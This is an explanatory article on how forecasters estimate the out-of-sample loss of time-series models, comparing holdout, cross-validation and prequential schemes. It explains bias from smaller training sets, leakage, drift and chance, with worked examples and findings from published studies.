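# Estimating the Out-of-Sample Loss of Forecasting Models: Which Methods Under-Estimate It, Which Over-Estimate It, and When

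## What is being estimated, and how each estimator works

A forecasting model is a rule, fitted to past observations of a quantity, that predicts its future values. A supermarket uses one to decide how much bread to order for Saturday, and a grid operator uses one to decide which power stations to start. Both have to judge the model using only past data.

A model's errors on the data used to fit it are a poor guide to its out-of-sample loss, because the model fits the noise in those data as well as their lasting pattern. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, traces this warning to a 1931 paper by Larson. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, states that only performance on new data, not used in the fitting, shows how accurate a model's forecasts are.

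Forecasters estimate a model's future loss by setting aside part of the series, fitting the model on the rest, and measuring its loss on the part they set aside. There are about a dozen established ways to choose that part. Each is a different estimator, and they can give quite different results for the same model and series. Since 2012, studies have compared these estimates with the models' actual loss on later data.

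### Loss, in and out of sample

A loss turns many forecast errors into one number. The most common loss in these studies is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If four daily forecasts miss by 3, −4, 0 and 5 loaves, the squared errors are 9, 16, 0 and 25, their mean is 12.5, and the RMSE is about 3.5 loaves. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

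RMSE is in the units of the series, so it is awkward to average across series measured in different units, such as loaves of bread and megawatts. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids this problem by dividing the average size of the model's errors by the average size of a naive forecast's errors. The naive forecast might, for instance, repeat the last value. A MASE below 1 means that the model beats the naive forecast. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* demonstrates MASE on data from the M3 forecasting competition, and *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026), the newest of the comparisons, uses it as the loss.

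Out-of-sample loss is the average error that a fitted model makes on data later than any used to build it. The requirement that the data be later is specific to time series. Schnaubelt notes that the usual definition of generalisation error assumes new observations drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Time series do not fit this assumption, because each value may depend on earlier ones and the process that generates them may change. He therefore defines the target as the expected error on unobserved future data.

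### Stationary and non-stationary series

A series is stationary when its statistical properties do not depend on the time of observation. If the timetable, the track and the number of passengers stay the same, the delays of the 8.15 weekday train have the same average and spread in March as in October. Monthly ice-cream sales in a growing town are not stationary, because they peak every summer and each peak is higher than the last, so the date helps predict the value. *Stationarity and differencing*, from the same online textbook, counts any series with a trend or a season as non-stationary. It counts a series that rises and falls in cycles of no fixed length as stationary, which often confuses people, because the timing of the peaks cannot be known in advance.

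The exact definition comes in two strengths. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* reserves the word "strict" for series in which the joint distribution of any collection of values never depends on time. That is too much to ask of most data, so practitioners settle for stationarity of order 2, which has three conditions:

- the mean of y_t is the same for every t;
- the variance of y_t is the same for every t;
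- the covariance between y_t and y_{t+k} depends on the distance k and not on t.

Classical cross-validation assumes that observations are independent and all follow one distribution. A stationary series can violate the first assumption. For example, if a train that breaks down on Monday is still missing on Tuesday, the delays on the two days are similar, even if the average delay doesn't change over the year. A series with drift, meaning that the process generating it changes over time, also violates the second assumption. Much of the disagreement over estimators is about which of these two violations causes the error in their estimates.

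Real series aren't labeled as stationary or non-stationary, so researchers have to test them. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) uses a test by Guy Nason whose null hypothesis is stationarity. The test estimates how a series' variation is spread over short and long time scales, then checks whether that pattern shifts over time. Shifts show up as large coefficients of a step-shaped function called the Haar wavelet. A series passes if the test finds no strong evidence of change, which doesn't prove that there was none, and short series pass more easily than long ones.

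### Turning a series into a table

Most of the models in these studies are general regression methods, such as random forests, that need a table with inputs in some columns and a target in another. The standard way to build this table from a time series is time-delay embedding, in which each row holds p consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. With p = 3, the seven daily sales figures 12, 15, 14, 18, 17, 21, 20 become four rows.

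| Row | Three days before | Two days before | Day before | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 20 |

The 18 is the target of row 1 and an input in rows 2, 3 and 4. In general, any two rows at most p places apart share at least one value. This is harmless as long as the forecaster trains on early rows and tests on late ones. But if row 1 is a test row and row 2 is a training row, the training data contain, as an input, the outcome the model has to forecast. This is called leakage, which means that information about a test outcome reaches the model through its training data.

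The choice of p also matters, because the table leaves out any dependence that reaches back more than p steps. Cerqueira and colleagues set p for each real series by the method of false nearest neighbours. This method adds lags one at a time and looks for pairs of rows that were similar only because they had too few lags. When adding another lag separates fewer than about 1% of pairs, p is large enough. Models that forecast several steps at once use the same kind of table, but each row's target is h consecutive values instead of one, so the rows overlap more.

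### The estimators on a series of 100 observations

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations, plus five earlier values to fill the inputs of the first rows. With p = 5 the table then has exactly 100 rows, and row t has y_t as its target. Every estimator amounts to a list of pairs, each made up of a set of training rows and a set of test rows with no row in common. The forecaster fits the model on the training rows of a pair, computes the loss on the test rows, does the same for every other pair, and averages:

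estimate = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_K) / K

The estimators differ only in the list. The proportions below, with K = 10, come from the 2019 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues and its sequel, *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021).

Holdout uses a single pair of training and test sets. For example, the forecaster trains on rows 1 to 70 and tests on rows 71 to 100. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), Bergmeir and Benítez noted that this was customary in traditional forecasting long before machine-learning methods arrived, but that it doesn't make full use of the data.

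Repeated holdout averages the losses from several randomly placed splits between training and test rows. The forecaster picks a row at random, say row 73, trains on the 60 rows that end there (14 to 73) and tests on the next ten (74 to 83). The forecaster does this nine more times and averages the ten losses. The chosen row must lie between 60 and 90 to leave room for 60 training rows and ten test rows, so rows 1 to 60 are never tested. Rows in the middle of the remaining stretch tend to be tested more often than those at its ends. For example, row 75 is in ten of the 31 possible test windows, while row 100 is in only one.

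Shuffled cross-validation ignores time order. The forecaster randomly splits the 100 rows into ten folds of ten, trains on nine folds, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. If row 41 is in the test fold and rows 40 and 42 are not, the model that forecasts row 41 has trained on both of its neighbours, and row 42 includes y₄₁ among its inputs. The advantage is that every row serves once as a test row and nine times as a training row, and no other scheme makes fuller use of a short series.

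Blocked cross-validation tests on each fold in turn, but without shuffling the rows first. With 100 rows and ten folds, the folds are rows 1 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on. When the test rows are 41 to 50, the training rows are 1 to 40 and 51 to 100. Training and test rows are adjacent only at the edges of the test block, so far fewer of them share values than with shuffled folds. But for every test fold except the last, the model trains on some observations that come after the ones it forecasts.

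The hv-blocked form also leaves out the rows next to the test block. If rows 41 to 50 are the test block, the forecaster drops rows 36 to 40 and 51 to 55 and trains on the remaining 80. A gap of p rows, here five, is just wide enough that the test and training rows share no values. The test rows use y₃₆ to y₅₀, while the training rows use values up to y₃₅ before the gap and from y₅₁ after it. Values on either side of the gap may still be correlated, so Schnaubelt advises a gap wide enough that observations that far apart are independent. Racine, who proposed the method in 2000, moved the test block forward one observation at a time, which would require fitting the model 90 times for 100 rows and a block of 11. Later studies use ten fixed blocks to save computing.

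Modified cross-validation applies the same precaution to shuffled folds. The forecaster draws ten test rows at random and discards every training row within p places of any of them. With p = 5, this leaves on average only about 31 of the 100 rows for training. Cerqueira and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that a model trained on so little data may under-fit.

Prequential estimation (the statistician Philip Dawid introduced the term, which joins "predictive" and "sequential", in 1984) goes through the series in order, using each block first for testing and then for training. In its growing-window form, with 100 rows split into ten blocks, the forecaster trains on rows 1 to 10 and tests on rows 11 to 20, then trains on rows 1 to 20 and tests on rows 21 to 30, and so on until it trains on rows 1 to 90 and tests on rows 91 to 100. The early tests among these nine evaluate models trained on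 very few rows, so a trimmed variant keeps only the last six, in which the training set has at least 40 rows.

A sliding window drops the oldest block whenever it adds a new one, so the model always trains on the ten rows just before the test block. Forecasters prefer it when they believe old data are no longer relevant. The gap variant leaves a block unused between training and testing, for example by training on rows 1 to 10 and testing on rows 21 to 30. Schnaubelt studies another form, in which each test covers all the data after the dividing line instead of only the next block. With lines at rows 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, rows 91 to 100 enter all five tests. This gives the most weight to the recent past, which is probably the best guide to the near future, but the first of those tests uses a model trained only on data up to row 50.

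Prequential estimation can also go one observation at a time. For example, the forecaster trains a model on the first ten rows, predicts row 11, adds that row to the training data, refits, predicts row 12, and so on to row 100. The training window may grow or slide here too. Fitting the model 90 times is quick for a linear regression but slow for a neural network, which is the main reason most comparisons use blocks.

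| Estimator | Training rows per fit | Fits | Share of rows tested | Trains on data later than the test rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 70 | 1 | 30% | Never |
| Repeated holdout | 60 | 10 | 40% at most | Never |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 90 | 10 | 100% | Yes |
| Blocked cross-validation | 90 | 10 | 100% | Yes, except in the last fold |
| hv-blocked cross-validation | 80 to 85 | 10 | 100% | Yes, except in the last fold |
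| Modified cross-validation | about 31 on average | 10 | 100% | Yes |
| Prequential, growing blocks | 10 to 90 | 9 | 90% | Never |
| Prequential, growing blocks, trimmed | 40 to 90 | 6 | 60% | Never |
| Prequential, sliding blocks | 10 | 9 | 90% | Never |
| Prequential, growing blocks with a gap | 10 to 80 | 8 | 80% | Never |
| Prequential, one observation at a time, growing | 10 to 99 | 90 | 90% | Never |
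| Prequential, one observation at a time, sliding | 10 | 90 | 90% | Never |

The schemes marked "never" in the last column are collectively called forward validation. They mimic real forecasting, in which future data are unavailable, but they use smaller training sets or fewer tests than blocked cross-validation allows.

### How the comparisons check an estimate

To grade an estimate, a researcher needs the future that it was about. The studies manufacture one by holding back the end of each series. Take a series with 143 rows:

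1. The researcher locks away the last 43 rows, about 30%.
2. Each estimator returns its figure from the first 100 rows alone, in the ways just described.
3. The researcher refits the same model on all 100 visible rows, as a forecaster would before putting it to use.
4. The refitted model forecasts the 43 hidden rows, and its loss on them is the measured later loss, the stand-in for the true out-of-sample loss.

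Cerqueira and colleagues (2019) forecast the hidden data one step ahead with immediate feedback. The model's parameters stay fixed after row 100, but its forecast for row 120 may use the actual values of rows 115 to 119. Because of the refit in step 3, the model whose loss is being estimated usually has more training data than any model the estimator tested, which is one of several reasons the estimates are biased.

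The amount of data hidden varies a little between studies. Cerqueira and colleagues hid the last 30% of each series in their 2019 study and again in their 2021 study of which estimator picks the best model. Schnaubelt hid the last 20%. The 2026 study hides the last 2h observations of every series, where h is the number of steps its models forecast at once. Its main design also keeps 30% of the series out of the visible data entirely, so they first appear in the hidden part. Some of the series are real and some are artificial. Researchers can generate a thousand artificial series from the same known process and choose how much drift to include, but that process may not resemble any real one.

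The grade itself is a subtraction. Cerqueira and colleagues take two measures from Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*:

signed error = estimate − measured later loss

absolute error = |estimate − measured later loss|

In the papers these are the predictive accuracy error (PAE) and the absolute predictive accuracy error (APAE). PAE, the signed error, is negative when the estimator under-estimates the loss (is optimistic) and positive when it over-estimates the loss (is pessimistic). The invented numbers below show why a study needs both measures.

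| Series | Measured later loss | Holdout estimate | Signed error | Blocked cross-validation estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | +3 | 9 | −1 |
| B | 20 | 19 | −1 | 18.5 | −1.5 |
| Average signed error | | | +1 | | −1.25 |
| Average absolute error | | | 2 | | 1.25 |

Blocked cross-validation has the smaller average absolute error, 1.25 against 2 for holdout, but its estimate is too low both times. Holdout's errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so its average signed error is closer to zero. The absolute error is more useful to someone who wants a reliable figure for one series, while someone worried about overstating a model's accuracy will care more about the sign. Schnaubelt combines the two by averaging the squared errors, then splits that average into squared bias (the square of the average signed error) and variance (the spread around the average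 signed error). For holdout in the table, the mean squared error is 5, of which 1 is squared bias and 4 is variance.

Errors are hard to average across series whose losses differ in size, because a miss of 3 is 30% of the loss on series A and would be 15% on series B. Researchers therefore often express the error as a percentage of the measured later loss, or use ranks. For each series, they rank the estimators by absolute error, with rank 1 for the closest, and then average the ranks over all the series. A few series with extreme errors have less effect on average ranks, but the ranks don't show how much the estimators' errors differ. An estimator that always comes second gets the same average rank whether its errors are slightly or much larger than those of the best estimator.

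The loss measured on the hidden 43 rows depends partly on chance. Every estimator will seem to over-estimate it if those rows happen to be calm, and to under-estimate it if they contain a shock unlike anything in the first 100 rows. No procedure using only the first 100 rows could have done better in the case of a shock. A comparison on a handful of series can mostly reflect such luck, so the number of series behind a finding matters as much as the size of the gap between estimators.

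### One procedure under several names

The same procedure appears under different names in forecasting, econometrics and machine learning, and some names cover more than one procedure.

| Estimator | Other names |
|---|---|
| Holdout | out-of-sample (OOS) evaluation, last-block validation, fixed-origin evaluation |
| Repeated holdout | Rep-Holdout, holdout in multiple testing periods |
| Shuffled cross-validation | K-fold, standard, randomised or random cross-validation; CV; rCV |
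| Blocked cross-validation | CV-Bl, bCV |
| hv-blocked cross-validation | CV-hvBl, h-blocked K-fold cross-validation, hbCV |
| Modified cross-validation | CV-Mod, non-dependent cross-validation |
| Prequential, growing blocks | Preq-Bls, growing-window forward-validation, time series cross-validation, TimeSeriesSplit |
| Prequential, sliding blocks | Preq-Sld-Bls, rolling-window forward-validation |
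| Prequential, one observation at a time | Preq-Grow and Preq-Slide, rolling-origin evaluation, interleaved test-then-train, time series cross-validation |

The term "time series cross-validation" causes the most confusion, because the procedure is a form of prequential estimation and never trains on data later than the test data. A post on R-bloggers (2011) says that forecasters usually call it rolling-origin evaluation, but the author prefers "cross-validation" because the procedure seems the natural counterpart of leave-one-out cross-validation. R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* uses the same name for a function that computes errors from a rolling forecast origin, with an optional sliding window. When a time series study reports that "cross-validation" did well, readers should therefore check which kind it tested.

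The origin is the point where the training data end. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, calls an evaluation with one origin "fixed origin", which is the same as holdout, and one that moves the origin forward "rolling origin". Schnaubelt uses "rolling-origin" only for the form in which each test set runs to the end of the data.

"Out-of-sample" (OOS) is also ambiguous. Bergmeir and colleagues (2018) use it for the evaluation that practitioners usually choose instead of cross-validation, and in their accompanying study they reserve the last block of each series for testing. In 2019, Cerqueira and colleagues applied the term to every forward scheme, including prequential ones, so "OOS methods" may mean only holdout in one paper and a wider group of methods in another. In their 2026 study, they use "time-wise cross-validation" for any scheme that splits every series at a point in time. Series-wise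 cross-validation, by contrast, trains on some series and tests on the later part of others, and it makes sense only for a model trained on many series at once.

"Validation set" means different things in different papers. Schnaubelt uses it for the test part of a split inside the visible data. Cerqueira and colleagues (2019) use it for the hidden data at the end, which Schnaubelt calls the test sample and the 2026 study calls the out-set.

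## Why an estimate comes out too low or too high

Four things can make an estimate differ from the loss measured later. The estimator tests models trained on less data than the final model, which normally makes the estimate too high. Leakage normally makes it too low. Drift can push it either way, depending on whether the series becomes harder or easier to predict. Chance can also push it either way, because test periods are short. All four can affect the same estimate and partly cancel out, so a signed error near zero doesn't rule any of them out.

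### Less training data than the final model

A learning curve plots a model's expected loss against the number of observations used to fit it. If the curve is still falling at the full sample size, the models that the estimator tests, which are fitted to fewer observations, make larger errors than the final model will, and the estimate is too high.

The learning curve has a simple approximate form for an autoregression, a linear model that predicts the next value from the last few. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, derived it for one-step forecasts of a stationary series with many observations:

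expected squared error ≈ σ² × (1 + k/n) + misfit

Here σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the series, k is the number of lags (past values used as inputs), n is the number of training observations, and the misfit is the loss added by leaving out lags that matter. The k/n term is the loss added by estimating k coefficients from limited data.

A correctly specified autoregression with five lags, fitted to a sample of 200 observations with noise variance σ² = 1, has an expected squared error of 1 + 5/200 = 1.025. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180 observations at a time, so its estimate is about 1 + 5/180 = 1.028, which is 0.3% too high. The same calculation for the other estimators gives the following figures.

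| Estimator | Training rows per fit | Expected estimate | Over-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 180 | 1.028 | 0.3% |
| Holdout, 70/30 | 140 | 1.036 | 1% |
| Prequential, growing blocks, last six tests only | 80 to 180 | 1.041 | 1.6% |
| Prequential, growing blocks, all nine tests | 20 to 180 | 1.079 | 5% |
| Prequential, sliding blocks | 20 | 1.250 | 22% |

The first test of the growing scheme, on a model fitted to 20 rows, accounts for about two of the five percentage points by which the scheme's estimate is too high. That figure is the least reliable, because the formula is a large-sample result and 20 observations are few for five coefficients. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, reproduce a formula for independent, normally distributed rows that amounts to replacing k/n with k/(n − k − 1). With this formula, the growing scheme's estimate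 is about 7% too high instead of 5%. For RMSE, all these percentages are roughly half as large.

Flexible models have steeper learning curves. With 50 lags instead of five, the same approximate formula implies that the ten-fold cross-validation estimate is about 2% too high and the holdout estimate almost 9% too high. An error that is negligible for a small linear model can therefore matter for a large one fitted to the same series.

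Starting the tests later reduces the over-estimate. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, analysed the use of prequential errors, accumulated one observation at a time, to choose the number of lags. In his result, the loss added by estimating the coefficients has a weight of about log(1/s)/(1 − s), where s is the share of the series before the first test. If testing starts after 10% of the series, the weight is 2.6, so estimating the coefficients adds 2.6 times as much loss to the average test as to the final model. The weight is 1.5 if testing starts after 40%, and it approaches 1 as the start moves towards the end of the series. In the five-lag example, starting after 10% gives an over-estimate of about 4%, and starting after 40% gives one of about 1%.

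Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, bounds this error for any forward validation scheme on a stationary series, provided the learning curve never rises. The scheme's average over-estimate is at least what its largest training set alone would give and at most what its smallest alone would give. For the growing scheme above, the bounds are 0.3% and 22%. Some models do get worse over a certain range of training sizes as data are added, and in that range the error can change sign.

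### Leakage

Leakage usually lowers the estimate because fitting can use information about the test outcomes to reduce the model's errors on them. A training row can leak information about a test row even if the two share no values. If a series changes slowly, the row just after a test row has similar inputs and a similar outcome, so a flexible model trained on that row can forecast the test row by reproducing its neighbour's outcome.

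Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of cutting a series into windows before splitting it into training and test sets, a common mistake that can let windows on either side of a boundary share days. To forecast a series of 1,462 daily temperatures, they trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, on short windows of consecutive days. They compared these leaky runs with clean runs, in which they split the series first.

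Under ten-fold cross-validation with unshuffled folds, leakage lowered the RMSE in all five configurations that Albelali and Ahmed compared. The RMSE fell from 1.94 to 1.86 degrees (3.7%) in the basic configuration and from 2.89 to 2.30 (20.5%) when the forecasts reached three steps ahead. With chronological splits, the reduction stayed below 5%, and in one case leakage raised the RMSE by 2.5%, which they attributed to noise.

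Leakage consistently lowered the cross-validation estimates, but the percentage differences are uncertain. The study covers one series and one type of model, and the clean cross-validation runs for two-step forecasts varied a lot, with a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47. It also compares two estimates with each other, not with the loss on later data. In the basic configuration, leakage lowered the cross-validation estimate to 1.86, which was still higher than the 1.66 from a clean chronological split.

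*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, describes a collapse in performance after switching to a chronological split as a warning sign. This sign isn't conclusive for a time series, because a chronological split also exposes the model to drift.

Forward validation can leak too when the forecasts reach several steps ahead. Suppose a shop forecasts sales three months ahead and makes its first test forecast at the end of June. The training row for May has August's sales as its target, and nobody knew those in June. When the forecast is h steps ahead, the last h − 1 training rows have this problem. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source forecasting application, describes a setting that removes them, but the user has to choose the number of rows.

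### What a scheme gives up by avoiding the future

A forecaster would like each test model to train on most of the series, the tests to cover most of the series, and all training data to come before the test data. Li proved in September 2026 that no scheme can do all three, and worked out the drawbacks of each compromise.

Let a be the share of the series in the smallest training set, and b the share that is tested at least once. Let f be the largest share that any one model trains on even though it comes after that model's first test row. Then, for every scheme,

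a + b ≤ 1 + f

The proof only requires counting rows. Suppose a series has 100 rows and the earliest test row is row 31. The tests then cover at most 70 rows. Only 30 rows come before row 31, so if the model tested on that row trains on 90 rows, at least 60 of them come from later in the series. Starting the tests later leaves more past data for training but fewer rows to test. The proof needs no statistical assumptions, so the inequality holds for any data, model and loss.

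Forward validation has f = 0, so its training share and tested share can add up to at most 1. Most of the schemes described earlier for 100 rows reach this limit, including the holdout (0.7 + 0.3), the trimmed prequential scheme (0.4 + 0.6) and the full growing scheme (0.1 + 0.9). Blocked cross-validation with ten folds has 0.9 + 1, so f must be at least 0.9, and the model that tests rows 1 to 10 does train on 90 later rows, 11 to 100.

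Growing prequential estimation looks worse here than it is, because a reflects only its smallest training set. Its average training set in the example is 50 rows. Li shows that forward validation cannot achieve a larger average with nine equal test blocks covering 90% of the series, and that the average would be below half the series if the blocks covered all of it.

A large training share also limits how far any future training rows can be from the test rows. Let d be the smallest distance in the scheme from a test row to a later training row. The rows between them are not used for training, so in a series of T rows d is at most (1 − a) × T. With 100 rows and 90% training, some test row is at most ten steps from the nearest future training row. Li combines the two results in one inequality, a + min(b, d/T) ≤ 1, where d counts as infinite for forward validation.

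The distance matters because it limits the harm. Li compares the expected loss on a test row with the loss the same model would have if its later training rows were statistically independent of everything up to that row:

|expected loss − expected loss without the leak| ≤ 2 × M × m(d)

M is the largest possible loss. The mixing coefficient m(d) measures how strongly the series d or more steps after any moment depends on the series up to that moment. It is zero if the two parts are independent. The number of future rows doesn't appear in the bound, so a thousand distant ones may distort the estimate less than a single adjacent one. If m(d) shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/10), widening the gap by ten steps cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.7.

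This part needs the series to be mixing, meaning that m(d) falls to zero as d grows. It doesn't need stationarity, which Li assumes only for the learning-curve results. It also needs a limit on the loss, which squared error doesn't have unless the data are bounded. The bound is a worst case over all models, and the leak has less effect on a model that can't exploit it. Li treats the proof by Bergmeir and colleagues that shuffled cross-validation is valid for some autoregressions as an instance of this.

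The bound limits the size of the error but not its sign. Li expects leakage to make estimates too low in practice because neighbouring outcomes are usually alike. If each outcome tended to be followed by one of the opposite sign, a model that copied a neighbouring row's outcome would do worse in the test than a model with no leak, and the estimate would be too high.

To show the difference between amount and distance, Li generated 3,000 independent random numbers and gave each row the sum of the next 20 as its label. Adjacent labels share 19 of their 20 terms, so their correlation is 0.95. The inputs were four moving averages of past numbers, which also change slowly. The model was a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training row with the most similar inputs and copies its label. Because the numbers are independent, the true correlation between forecasts and labels is zero.

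Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of +0.32, while contiguous five-fold cross-validation, which uses the same amount of future data, gave +0.004 with a standard error of 0.012. When Li then removed the training rows closest to each test row, the false skill shrank.

| Rows removed on each side | Reported correlation |
|---|---|
| None | +0.34 |
| 2 | +0.13 |
| 4 | +0.07 |
| 6 | +0.04 |
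| 8 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.01 |
| 12 | below +0.01 |
| 16 or more | about 0 |

The nearest-neighbour rule exploits overlapping labels almost ideally, so +0.32 is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The +0.004 makes contiguous folds look better than they would on a short series, because each block has 600 rows and very few of them lie near a boundary. With 100 rows, ten folds and five lags, half of the test block of rows 41 to 50 leaks, because the outcomes of rows 46 to 50 all reappear as inputs in training rows 51 to 55.

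### Purging and embargo

In a 2018 finance book, Marcos López de Prado described two ways to keep training data separate from test data. Purging deletes training rows whose outcomes overlap in time with those of the test rows. An embargo also deletes training rows right after the test block, where values may still be correlated with the test outcomes even without overlap. The gap in hv-blocked cross-validation does much the same.

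In Li's noise experiment, a test block covering rows 601 to 1,200 has labels that extend to row 1,220. Li purged 20 rows on each side of the block, and five-fold cross-validation then reported a correlation of 0.000. An embargo of ten more rows after the block would bring the number of rows removed to 50, or 2% of the 2,400 training rows. On a series of 200 rows with folds of 40, the same purge and embargo would remove 50 of the 160 training rows, and the smaller training set would again cause an over-estimate. Li advises a gap equal to the length of the labels plus two or three times the memory of the series, and fewer folds if that removes too much data.

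*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) describes a typical use, in which researchers trained random forests on market measures computed over past windows and deleted five days of data around each test block. They point out that some tests still came before their training data, which a trader would not yet have, so they used a different procedure for part of their analysis.

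Neither precaution corrects for drift, because both remove only information that fades with distance from the test block. Suppose a bakery's sales double when a rival closes, and the test block covers the months just after the closure. Forward validation trains only on sales from before the closure, so its model makes large errors at first, as the bakery's real forecasts would have. Blocked cross-validation also trains on the years after the test block, when sales were at the new level. Deleting a month of data on either side of the test block leaves those years in the training data.

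Li gives an extreme example of this. If the values of a series are independent but their distribution changes over time, the mixing coefficient is zero at every distance, and so is the bound on leakage. But a model trained on data from after the test period has been trained on the conditions it is tested in, whereas the final model won't have been trained on the conditions it has to forecast. Li concludes that only forward validation can account for this.

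### Drift

Drift can make an estimate either too high or too low. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2006) forecast inflation each quarter with an autoregression refitted on all data up to that date. Its RMSE for inflation over the next four quarters was 1.89 percentage points in 1970–1983 and 0.62 in 1984–2004. A forecaster at the end of 1983 who used the RMSE since 1970 to estimate the RMSE over the next two decades would have over-estimated it threefold.

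The opposite happened a decade earlier, when a simple inflation model that Nelson and Schwert had estimated on data from 1953 to 1971 forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Stock and Watson attribute this to shocks with a lasting effect on inflation, whose standard deviation rose from about 0.5 points before 1970 to nearly 1.5 in the 1970s. A loss estimated on the earlier data would have been far too low. The model worked well again in the late 1980s and 1990s, after the shocks had become smaller.

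Drift changed the relationship between past and future inflation as well as the size of the shocks. Stock and Watson found that the coefficients of a suitable autoregression changed in the mid-1980s, and that autoregressions then described inflation less well than before. A model fitted before such a change tends to have a higher loss after it. But the shocks also became smaller, which outweighed this effect, and the overall loss dropped by two thirds. So even a forecaster who knows that a relationship is about to change can't be sure whether the loss estimate will be too low or too high.

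Testing only on recent data reduces the error from drift but leaves fewer test results to average. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) derives the best tradeoff when the expected loss changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. Drift can throw off an average over the last k periods by up to about kΔ, while the error due to chance shrinks like 1/√k. The best window length is proportional to Δ to the power −2/3, and the remaining error is proportional to the cube root of Δ. If drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error is twice as large.

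Forecasters don't know Δ, so the paper proposes a rule for choosing the window from the data. The rule compares the average over a long window with the averages over shorter, more recent ones. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it treats the difference as drift and penalises the longer window.

### Chance

If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the average squared error over m test rows has a standard error of about √(2/m) times its value. For the autoregression with 200 observations, this is 18% for a holdout with 60 test rows, 11% for the growing prequential scheme with 180, and 10% for ten-fold cross-validation with 200. Small training sets caused errors of 1%, 5% and 0.3%, respectively. In this example of a single short series, chance is by far the largest source of error, so testing more rows is worth losing some training data.

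Li shows that forward validation can't remove both the error due to chance and the error from shorter training sets. Testing a larger share of the series reduces the first but shortens the average training set, so even the lowest total error is above what full training and full testing would give.

The loss later measured on the hidden part has its own chance error, say another 18% if that part also has 60 rows, so the signed error on one series varies by about 26%. Averaged over 1,000 independent series, this variation falls to about 0.8%, and a systematic error of a few per cent becomes visible. A large study can therefore establish that an estimator is slightly pessimistic, but that finding is almost useless for judging its estimate on one particular series.

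Correlation between errors makes an estimate more likely to be far too low or too high by chance. Forecasts several steps ahead cover overlapping periods, and *4Cast Lab* notes that even the best possible forecasts h steps ahead have errors that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. For a series that moves by independent normal steps, 60 overlapping forecasts twelve steps ahead give about as much information about the average squared error as seven or eight independent ones.

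Tests on part of the history also provide limited information about the rest. Suppose a forecaster tests 30% of the history and wants the average loss over all of it. If the loss in the other 70% could be 10 points higher without affecting the test results, Li shows that, in the worst case, any estimate based on those results is off by at least 3.5 points on average. A holdout that covers only calm years has this problem, however many rows it contains.

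Even when data are independent, cross-validation doesn't estimate quite what forecasters want, which is the expected loss of the particular model they fitted to their data. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression with normal noise, cross-validation is better at estimating the average loss of models fitted to many hypothetical data sets of the same kind. Once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the actual model's loss, so cross-validating on a different set of outcomes for the same inputs would be just as informative about that loss. The result also covers a single split into training and test data. Studies that grade estimators measure the later loss of one fitted model, so part of each error they record comes from variation in that loss that these methods can't track.

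Standard error bars can understate the chance error in a loss estimate. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a classifier to 90 observations with 1,000 inputs. The 90% intervals around the cross-validation estimate missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The usual formula treats the test errors as independent, but cross-validation uses each observation for both training and testing, so errors in different folds are correlated. In a time series, neighbouring errors are often correlated too, which is probably a second reason the usual intervals are too narrow.

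## The case for cross-validation

Chance is often the largest source of error in a loss estimate from a short series. Cross-validation reduces this error by testing every row instead of one stretch of the series, as a holdout does. Christoph Bergmeir has argued for cross-validation on these grounds since 2012, in papers with José Benítez, Mauro Costantini, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo.

Bergmeir and Benítez judge an evaluation by two standards from a 2000 review by Tashman. It should be adequate, meaning that it includes enough forecasts at each horizon, and diverse, meaning that the measured error doesn't depend on special events in the series. A single test block at the end of a short series can fail both standards. For example, if a bakery's last 30 days include a street festival, the holdout error mostly reflects how well the model forecasts sales during a festival.

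The usual defence of holdout is that the most recent data best resemble future data. Bergmeir and Benítez accept that this may often be true, but point out that the last block can differ from both the earlier data and the future. They add that if recent data do matter most, the forecaster should give them more weight when fitting the model, not only when testing it.

### Earlier warnings and remedies

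Doubts about cross-validation predate this defence. In 1986 Hart and Wehrly showed that it works badly for choosing how much to smooth a curve when the errors around the curve are correlated. A lightly smoothed curve follows runs of similar errors, and because the neighbours of each left-out point belong to the same run, following the run looks like good prediction.

Blocked cross-validation began in 1988, when Snijders tested on uninterrupted blocks of time. He compared it with holdout for basic linear forecasting methods, found no clear winner, and recommended holdout because it needs only one fit. In 1994 Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed testing on one observation at a time and dropping the h observations on either side of it from the training data. In 2000 Racine widened the test observation to a block of v observations, which gave hv-blocked cross-validation its name.

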